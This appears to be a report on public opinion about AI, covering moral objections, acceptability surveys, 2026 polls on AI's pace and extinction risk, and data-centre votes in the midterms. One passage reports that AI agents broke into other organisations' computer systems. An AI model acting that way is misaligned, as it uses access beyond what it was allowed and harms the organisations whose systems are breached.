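The finding also does not show where the general attitude comes from. The early versions took it as support for the idea that people have moral intuitions first and find reasons later. The latest version says only that it indicates a general moral sentiment rather than separate judgements of risk and benefit. The more cautious wording is better, because a belief such as "technology companies cannot be trusted" would also make a person's answers about art, law and romance similar, and that belief might rest on evidence.

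People who moralized AI usually defended their opposition in practical terms. According to the summary on Marginal Revolution, this is rationalization, and a person who offers three different objections that each weaken under scrutiny is probably expressing a feeling. That will sometimes be true, but people also choose the arguments they expect their listener to accept, and someone who thinks AI art is wrong in itself may also be correct that it takes work away from illustrators.

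### Moral views and actual use

The fourth study tested whether these attitudes affect behaviour. The researchers gave people from two of the earlier surveys, 75 and 573 days later, a task in which using AI would benefit them, which another version of the paper describes as a grading task. People whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than about five sixths of people.

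This is better evidence than a survey alone, because participants lost something by refusing AI and had given their answers long before the task. It does not prove that moral conviction caused the refusal, because people who moralize AI may also have had less practice with it or trusted it less to grade accurately, and either would reduce their use.

The effect is also too small to indicate a taboo. People almost entirely avoid what they consider taboo, such as eating human flesh. But if each further standard deviation reduces AI use by another 42%, someone two standard deviations above the average would still use AI about a third as much as the average person.

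### The authors' argument about moralizing

Inzlicht, who calls AI a "normal technology", thinks people should moralize as little as possible, and should let evidence change their minds when they do. He fears what happens when people judge by fixed rules regardless of results. He points out that majorities in many populations have considered homosexuality an abomination, and that no one can refute them if they hold that kind of moral conviction.

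Oldemburgo de Mello has more sympathy for the moralizers. She wants them to keep their convictions but objects to their withdrawing from the discussion, as the title of her essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) suggests. She argues that AI companies have money and lobbyists while the moralizers have little power, so critics need to be accurate if they want companies and policymakers to take them seriously. She has also suggested that keeping the fiercest critics in the discussion is harder than getting AI's champions to build responsibly. One reader correctly objected that her studies did not compare the two, since all of them concern the public and the press.

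Two months later, Oldemburgo de Mello returned to the subject in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). According to Inzlicht's introduction, she accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about moralization. Inzlicht adds that she criticizes him too, and stresses that the moralizers are a minority, however loud.

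Inzlicht's example shows that absolute convictions can be terrible, but some are admirable. Most people would refuse to reconsider their opposition to slavery if an economist told them that it raised output. Consequence insensitivity is about how firmly someone holds a view, not whether the view is right. It still helps predict politics, since safety tests and lower prices will not win over an absolute opponent.

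### Which uses do people reject?

Opposition varies so much between uses that it helps to compare many of them. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 applications. The sample matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person rated 12 applications from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable) and ticked any of five moral qualities that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability.

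| Use of AI | Average rating | Called it risky | Called it beneficial | Called it unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 62% |
| Merging a pet with AI to make it cleverer | 1.77 | 63% | 10% | 87% |
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 50% |
| Looking after children with a robot | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 78% |
| Having a romance with a robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 97% |
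| Thanking an AI assistant politely | 6.01 | 0% | 60% | 19% |

Only about 70 people rated each application, so small differences between rows mean little. People rejected robot judges and robot lovers almost equally, but for different reasons. Nearly everyone thought the robot judge was risky, while only half thought it was unnatural. Fewer than half thought the robot lover was risky, but almost everyone thought it was unnatural. If any use of AI provokes a reaction like the one to human cloning, it is probably romance.

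Eriksson and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from the five qualities. They fitted a formula to 99 of the 100 applications, used it to predict the average rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for each application. The formula accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings, compared with 69.6% when it included only risk and benefit. So people seem to weigh advantages and dangers much of the time, but also care about honesty, accountability and whether an application seems natural.

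The first figure probably exaggerates how well the qualities explain people's judgements, because someone who dislikes an application may tick every bad quality on the list. When the researchers allowed for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted an application with those of people who rejected it, the qualities accounted for 46.6% of the variation. This study does not contradict the finding that some people are absolute opponents, because averages can conceal individuals who refuse to weigh anything.

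People with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect). The applications people had used most were also the ones they rated most acceptable, with correlations of about 0.7. The researchers suspect both that familiarity reduces objections, as it seems to have done with IVF, and that people try only what they already approve of.

Another way to test whether people object to AI on principle is to ask what they would accept if it did a job better than a person. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley, *Performance or Principle*, that asked Americans this about 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with AI as it was at the time, and 58% when Friis and Riley described an AI that outperformed people at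 lower cost. Only 12% of the occupations, including caring, therapy and spiritual leadership, remained morally off limits.

These results are more compatible than they first appear, because Oldemburgo de Mello's team counted people while Friis and Riley counted occupations. A fifth of the public may refuse to weigh the benefits of AI art even if most people drop their objections to most kinds of automation once the machine is good enough.

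### Does horror at killer robots spread?

Autonomous weapons ought to be a favourable case for a taboo, since they involve killing. Opponents have also organised a campaign and have a slogan, "killer robots". In the study of 100 applications, the two with the lowest ratings were letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs and letting it decide whether to launch conventional ones.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, tested whether people who hold this objection extend it to other military uses of AI. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. To measure principled opposition, they asked whether people agreed with three statements:

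1. Machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.
2. Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.
3. The use of lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

They then asked how appropriate six military uses were. Three were non-lethal, such as finding safe evacuation routes. The other three were picking possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

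The last of these was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The question described a defensive weapon, and support might have been lower for an offensive one.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people with strong principled objections were no less favourable than other people to the six uses taken together. The estimated effect was -0.01 points for each extra point of opposition, too small to distinguish from zero. Objections did reduce support for the weapon that kills without human approval, but the standardized effect was only -0.17, compared with 0.74 for believing that AI benefits society. Principled opponents were very slightly more favourable than others to the non-lethal uses.

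The moral objection is real, but people confine it to the act itself. They do not seem to think an army that uses AI to read satellite photographs has taken a step towards murder. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that, as Miller predicted, horror at one use will turn the public against the whole technology.

People who saw greater risks in AI, including a possible threat to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of its military use after the researchers controlled for other attitudes. The researchers had predicted the opposite. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is powerful also expect rival countries to use it, and want their own army to keep up. They cannot test this with a single survey, but if it is right, fear of a technology can increase support for building it, whereas disgust presumably would not.

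### What AI users lose when others find out

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), by Reif, Larrick and Soll of Duke University, reports four experiments with 4,439 participants on how people judge those who use AI. In the first, participants imagined using either an AI tool or another kind of software at work. Compared with the other group, those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell anyone about using the tool.

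Their fears were justified. In the second experiment, participants judged an employee described as getting help from AI to be lazier and less competent than one who got other help or none. In the third, participants played managers choosing whom to hire. Those who rarely used AI themselves tended to prefer candidates who did not use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who did. In the last experiment, participants penalized AI users largely because they assumed such people were lazy, and they penalized them less when AI was clearly useful for the job.

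These conditions make the penalty look temporary. If people stop thinking badly of AI users once they use AI themselves, the stigma should weaken as use spreads, although it could last where people value effort for its own sake, as in schools. The stigma against smoking, by contrast, grew as more people quit, because fewer had a reason to defend the habit.

Audiences also penalize AI use. A table of experiments compiled by the marketing blog Dejan includes a series by Raj and colleagues, in which 27,491 participants read creative writing labeled as the work of a person or of AI. They valued the same text less when it was labeled as AI's work, mostly because it seemed less authentic, and mentioning that a human had also worked on it did not help. In 13 further experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted others less after they disclosed using AI. In another study in the table,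 listeners rated AI-generated songs above human ones, but they were less willing to pay or to listen again after learning where the songs came from.

A person who enjoys a song until told that a machine made it is objecting to the song's origin rather than its sound, much as people object to a forged painting. The objection can be sincere and can cost musicians who use AI a lot of money, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to fear AI.

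Dang and Liu (2026), in *Dehumanization risks associated with artificial intelligence use*, review research on situations in which using AI leads people to see the user, or themselves, as less than fully human. Dehumanization is a more serious form of contempt than a charge of laziness, and psychologists often associate it with disgust. Dang and Liu describe this as a risk in certain situations, but not the usual response to someone using a chatbot.

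### Anger among the young

Young Americans are becoming angrier about AI. In early 2026 Gallup found that 31% of people aged 14 to 29 felt angry about it, up from 22% a year earlier. The share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. About half of this age group used AI every week.

Using AI while being angry about it would be odd if the anger were disgust, because people usually avoid what disgusts them. But they can use a product every day while resenting the company that makes it or the employer who expects them to use it. Anger can be politically powerful, in some ways more so than disgust, because it gives people someone to blame. But better wages, compensation or a change of management may satisfy an angry person, while none of these would make cloning a child acceptable to someone who found it abhorrent.

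Other hostility comes from fear for one's livelihood. In *‘I don’t need help’*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) reported in April that more American workers were experimenting with AI but scepticism was still widespread. Their headline describes some people who refuse AI as resisters "who smell their own extinction".

### How close is this to a taboo?

Of the uses in these studies, romance with AI probably comes closest to a visceral taboo. Almost everyone in Eriksson's sample called a robot lover unnatural, and most opponents of AI companions in Oldemburgo de Mello's surveys said that no benefit would change their minds. But calling something unnatural on a questionnaire is weak evidence of a gut reaction, and companies advertise AI companions openly, which would be hard to do if it were shameful even to propose the idea.

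For most other uses, the evidence is weaker still. Some people refuse to weigh the benefits of AI art, but many others object only until the machine does the job well. The Duke participants thought an AI user was lazy, a much milder judgment than the outrage that people in Tetlock's research directed at an administrator who put a price on a child's life. None of these studies tested reactions to a person who proposed a new use of AI, so it is unclear whether people would condemn someone for the proposal alone.

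None of the studies measured attitudes to building more capable systems. Oldemburgo de Mello asked about uses such as art and companionship, Jungherr asked about armies, and none of the 100 applications is training an AI that surpasses people. The closest is an organisation that forces an AI to perform tasks beyond its safety parameters. It received an average rating of 1.61, among the lowest, and 93% called it risky. That suggests people would condemn a developer who ignored safety limits, even if they had no objection to AI development as such.

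Existing hostility to AI might spread to its developers. If people have one general attitude to AI, those who morally object to AI art and companionship would be the first to morally object to building superintelligence. But they are a minority, and the survey on military AI suggests that an objection to one use does not automatically extend to similar uses.

People look down on AI users because they think the work is lazy, fake or dishonest, whereas the case for banning superintelligence is that it would be extremely capable. Someone who dismisses chatbots as tools for cheating on essays may find it hard to believe that a later version could threaten humanity. Campaigners who encourage contempt for AI could therefore make their warnings about its power less credible.

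## What do people say about AI's dangers, and does it affect their votes?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most also want AI companies to go more slowly, though the size of that majority depends heavily on the question asked. But in early summer, very few voters had counted AI among the issues that mattered most to them.

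### The main American polls

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls with their original wording. The share who thought AI was moving too fast, or who wanted companies to slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%. Two yearly surveys, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), cover AI's effects more generally. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports on a survey by the firm Public First for the news site Politico, and Common Dreams reports on one by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey about superintelligence specifically.

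| Pollster | Interviews (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace in the US? | 59% too quickly, 33% right pace, 6% too slowly |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
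| Gallup, with Bentley University | Yearly survey | Adults | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
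| Data for Progress | Published in early September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Would you support a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue it for its benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
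| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
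| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September | 1,000 registered voters | Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly, 21% right pace, 1% too slowly |

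People who say AI is moving too fast fear different things. Most commonly, they expect it to destroy jobs. Pew found that 71% of adults expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce jobs within ten years. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure. In the poll run by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

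Fear of extinction is also common when pollsters ask about it. In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together that is 63% of adults, but a "moderate" risk could mean a 2% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. Hardly anyone had thought about this danger a few years earlier, so some of these answers are probably guesses.

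When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) doing harm on their own. This makes the 73% less useful to campaigners than it looks, because a ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the second danger, and people who fear criminals or governments might prefer laws against misuse. Many people also reject the idea that AI is wrong in itself. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits.

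### Why the results vary

CBS and Quinnipiac interviewed people about a week apart and got very different results. In the CBS poll, 55% wanted companies to slow or stop AI development, including 12% who chose "stop". The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) says that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac offered similar choices, but it asked about "powerful" systems and specified that companies would slow down or stop only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. In that poll, 77% chose one of those two options, including 30% who chose "stop". The two samples may have differed in other ways, but a margin of error of about three points in each poll cannot explain a 22-point gap.

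The condition makes stopping sound temporary and sensible, like testing a medicine before selling it. But it leaves open who would evaluate the systems and what would count as passing, so someone who expects the tests to take a month and someone who expects them to take thirty years could both choose "stop".

The word "pause" is just as vague. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on Politico's poll, the pause option described AI as already good enough and presented a pause as a way to reduce risks. Nearly half of Americans chose it. A few days later, just 12% told CBS that companies should stop development, even though a pause is a temporary stop. Many of those who chose a pause would probably have chosen "slow down" if Politico had offered it.

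Answers also change when pollsters let people avoid taking sides. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer, while 39% saw more harm. When NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters in February and March whether AI's benefits outweighed its costs, 57% thought the costs were greater and 34% the benefits (Washington Times, 2026). The two surveys could therefore be cited to support opposite claims about whether most Americans think AI is harmful.

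None of the poll questions Hendrix collected on the pace of AI development mention competition with China, the usual argument against slowing down. In September, President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". Voters would hear this argument repeatedly in any real debate about a pause, so these polls probably overstate how much support a pause would keep.

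Other questions suggest that the argument about China would persuade many people, though perhaps not most. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important, compared with about eight in ten for human control. Irtafax, a Ukrainian news site, reports that almost half of Trump's voters told Politico's pollsters that the United States should not fall behind in AI even if keeping up meant taking risks. Fox News (2026) found in May that voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating AI regulation with other countries and acting independently. In April, another Fox News poll found that American competitiveness was the only area in which more voters thought AI helped (38%) than hurt (32%). A better test would be to tell a random half of a sample about competition with China and compare their answers about a pause with the other half's.

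Reminding people of possible medical cures might also reduce support for a pause. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that only 17% expected AI to be good for the United States over the next ten years, but 57% expected it to be good for medical research. Politico's question mentioned benefits in general, and a pause still beat continued development by 17 points, though without majority support.

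Safety rules are more popular than a halt, even when pollsters mention a drawback. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. A year earlier, according to the campaign group Public Citizen (2026), Gallup had found 80% in favour of keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. People who give these answers may expect safe AI to be slightly delayed, and might not accept never getting it.

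Polls by campaigners or their allies need particular care. Data for Progress asked about a bill by Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and combined a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence in one question. Voters who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both, so we can't infer from the 68% who said yes how popular the ban would be by itself.

In a separate question on superintelligence, the Bryson Gillette survey found 58% opposed to companies building it. The survey defined superintelligence as AI that would outperform people at almost any task, and gave science, strategy and persuasion as examples. This is close to the usual definition, though it may sound alarming. Bryson Gillette is a communications firm, and an earlier survey by the firm, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which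 campaigns against superintelligence. Still, both firms' results fall within the range that Hendrix found in polls by news organisations and a university, so sponsorship alone is unlikely to explain the majorities.

### Did opinion change after the summer of 2026?

In the months before these autumn polls, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems. In September an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's safety research, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to moderate its pace. These events might seem to explain the large majorities for slowing down.

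The best available comparison suggests that views of AI's harms changed little over the summer. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. Quinnipiac had already reported in March that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good, so that shift came before the summer.

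However, a question about daily life may be a poor way to detect a change. An agent that breaks into a software company does not affect most people's day, and someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for its question about human survival, so nobody can tell from that poll whether the 73% was new.

Americans have worried about AI for several years. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew finished its latest interviews in June, before the break-ins became public. The share who told Gallup that AI does "more harm than good" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% of the people YouGov interviewed that July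 wanted to slow AI down, while 8% wanted to speed it up.

Young adults are an exception to this stability. Pew found that the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among older people, most of the increase came before the end of 2023. Young adults were becoming more worried well before the September warnings, and a likelier reason is that more of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. That share rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to Pew.

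Other pairs of polls look comparable but are not. Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three main answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the figure was 75% in Pew's poll and 65% in AP-NORC's. It is hard to believe that opinion moved towards the AI companies over the summer, so the difference more likely comes from the pollsters' methods.

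Politico's two polls, both conducted by Public First, have a similar problem. In April, 44% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), and in September 48% chose a pause. The four-point difference does not measure a trend, because a person can think AI is developing too quickly without wanting to pause it.

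The Data for Progress poll came out the day after Coxon resigned, so voters must have given most or all of their answers before they heard his warning. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the insiders' warnings, though the warnings may not have caused it. The events may also have made people care more about AI without changing their positions, a shift that questions about pace would not detect.

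### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

A norm would be easier to maintain if both parties' voters supported it, and for now many of them do. In The Economist's poll, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. The Republican share was below half only in the CBS poll, where 41% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats wanted companies to slow down or stop.

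The surveys do not establish that the gap between the parties has grown since the Fox News poll in January, when it was only ten points, because the gap varies with the question. In February and March, Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a difference of 24 points. Data for Progress found a difference of only nine points in support for the bill, which had two progressive sponsors. Trump's resistance to a slowdown, and the Democrats' attacks on him for it, could well push the parties apart.

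Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI by early autumn. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few people thought either party had an advantage on it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans therefore doubt that the government will regulate AI well but still want it to try, mostly because they trust the companies even less.

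### Opinion in other countries

Public First also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries for Politico. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with Canada, France and Spain in between. Between 30% and 40% of adults in each country wanted development to continue. More than half in every country thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) adds that worry about the pace of AI mostly crossed party lines in Europe and Canada, while Americans were more divided.

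According to Magyar Nemzet's *ennyien rettegnek attól, hogy a mesterséges intelligencia elpusztítja az emberiséget* (2026), 53% of people in Canada and Britain would accept their country falling behind in AI if that guaranteed safety. This is a smaller sacrifice for them than for Americans, whose companies lead the industry. The result is also weak evidence of what they would accept if their governments had to give up an industry they already had.

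Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, considers the results a typical panic about a new technology. According to Magyar Nemzet, he argued that a third of the respondents had never or very rarely used AI software, so they knew it mainly through frightening predictions. Experience may reassure some people, but young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, and their worry has risen the most.

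Outside these countries, people seem more favourable to AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. This is compatible with Politico's results, because someone can like the AI that exists and still want its makers to stop there. But all six countries in Politico's poll are rich and Western, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the world. Even in Europe, Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey that found people wanted rules rather than bans.

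### How much did AI matter in the midterms?

Salience is how much an issue affects how people vote or act, as distinct from what they tell pollsters about it. The American magazine The Argument measured both in a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

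Twenty-five percent of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI among their top two priorities. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did rank AI that highly. They made up roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, and voters in general were almost as likely to name AI. These numbers are small and rounded, but they suggest that believing AI would probably end humanity made hardly any difference to whether a person treated AI as a political priority.

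The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is only one possible explanation. Some may not quite believe the answer they gave about extinction. Others may believe it but think they can do nothing. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about AI, mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". An issue is also unlikely to decide a vote if the candidates seem to agree on it, and in June few voters could have named a difference between the parties on extinction.

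AI seemed to matter much more in the midterm elections on 3 November. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same question as covering both AI and data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. American networks have usually shared an exit poll, so CBS may be reporting the same result as NBC.

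The 6% in June and the 23% in November are compatible because the questions were so different. The Argument limited people to two issues, while the exit poll let them call any number crucial, and many did. Global News' *Here’s how Trump and Republicans lost the U.S. midterms* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in a separate Associated Press survey said government corruption was crucial. Salience may also have increased, since five months of news and campaigning had passed and some candidates had begun to disagree about data centres.

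Before the election, a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centres among Wisconsin voters, but they ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Nazzaro and Frazin likewise name the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' main concerns on election day.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and some of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), two survey researchers argue that the issue helped the party. In a survey of 1,000 adults that August, 48% of those who opposed data centres intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

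That association does not show that data centres changed anyone's vote. Voters who had already turned against Trump might have come to oppose data centres because he supported them. The CBS exit poll found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. For these voters at least, their opposition was too weak to outweigh party loyalty.

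In the Associated Press survey, about two thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and roughly eight in ten of them backed the Democratic candidate. Even in Texas, where Democrats who opposed data centres won, inflation was helping the party. About two in ten voters there said inflation had caused them severe hardship, and about three quarters of those voters supported the Democrat for the Senate. These findings make it hard to accept the view of Aidan Yao, an investment analyst at Amundi, who told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

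But politicians may respond to an issue before it has decided an election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called his pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium on building them. Abbott evidently feared that the issue might lose him votes, and that fear changed the state's policy regardless of how many he actually lost.

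### What were people voting against?

Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centres. Voters sided with the restrictions in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. Another tracker listed 33 restrictions as passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen results still to come, so the total depends on which measures are counted.

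The near-unanimous result needs some qualification. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, and campaigners are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where a project has already angered people. Some measures banned data centres or imposed a temporary moratorium, but others limited their energy use, required a local vote before construction, or only advised officials to act. Talking Points Memo also counts a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

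National surveys show that the opposition extends beyond these places. In August, 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their community, as did 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll. Annenberg found only 49% opposed in February and March, but its survey let people say they were neutral, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, so much of the apparent increase may come from the different answer options.

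The August survey also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, which avoids suggesting reasons to them:

| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, such as draining water supplies | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise and ugly buildings | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

The three local or environmental reasons add up to 53%, about four times the share who expressed distrust of AI. Earlier CBS polling also found that people worried mainly about the environment and resources. Respondents were more likely to think data centres were good for local tax revenue than bad for it, so the opposition does not come from a belief that data centres bring no benefits.

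Attitudes to AI still matter, since the CBS exit poll found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Someone who expects AI to take her job has less reason to put up with a noisy data centre beside her house. She may mention the noise to a pollster because it is the most obvious complaint, or the one a planning committee would listen to.

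Campaigners tend to explain the result by the issue they work on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fear of being replaced by AI, along with rising energy prices. Lori Lodes, the president of Climate Power, said that the issue "really defined affordability for folks". Both can be right about some voters. Data centres are among the few visible parts of the AI industry, so people with different complaints can oppose the same data centre.

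Voters' reasons would matter if a company addressed the local complaints. If a developer paid for its own power supply, recycled its water and built far from any houses, a voter who cared only about bills and noise might drop her objection, even if its computers were training a superintelligence. The Free Press Journal cites analysts who expect tighter regulation and some projects to move to other states. That would satisfy many of the people who voted for restrictions without stopping anyone from building more powerful AI.

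## Could public worry support a norm against the most dangerous AI?

According to the best-known theory of how norms develop between states, a small group usually starts them, without a large part of the public having to care intensely at first. If that is right, a norm against dangerous AI could begin even though only 6% of American voters named AI as one of their two most important issues in June 2026.

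### How norms begin and spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the life of a successful norm. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was so affected by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. Norm entrepreneurs need the right words as well as the right arguments. Campaigners against female genital mutilation, for example, made little progress while people called it "female circumcision".

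In the second stage, the cascade, governments copy one another. This rarely begins before about a third of states have accepted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than 80 years to get that far, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, when twenty states allowed women to vote. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel landmines moved faster, from 60 supporting states in May 1997 to 124 that December. Governments that join late often face no pressure at home. They join because they want other countries to respect them and because their leaders want to think well of themselves.

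In the last stage, people follow the norm out of habit and stop discussing it. Few people now ask, for example, whether slavery is useful. Many proposed norms never reach the second stage.

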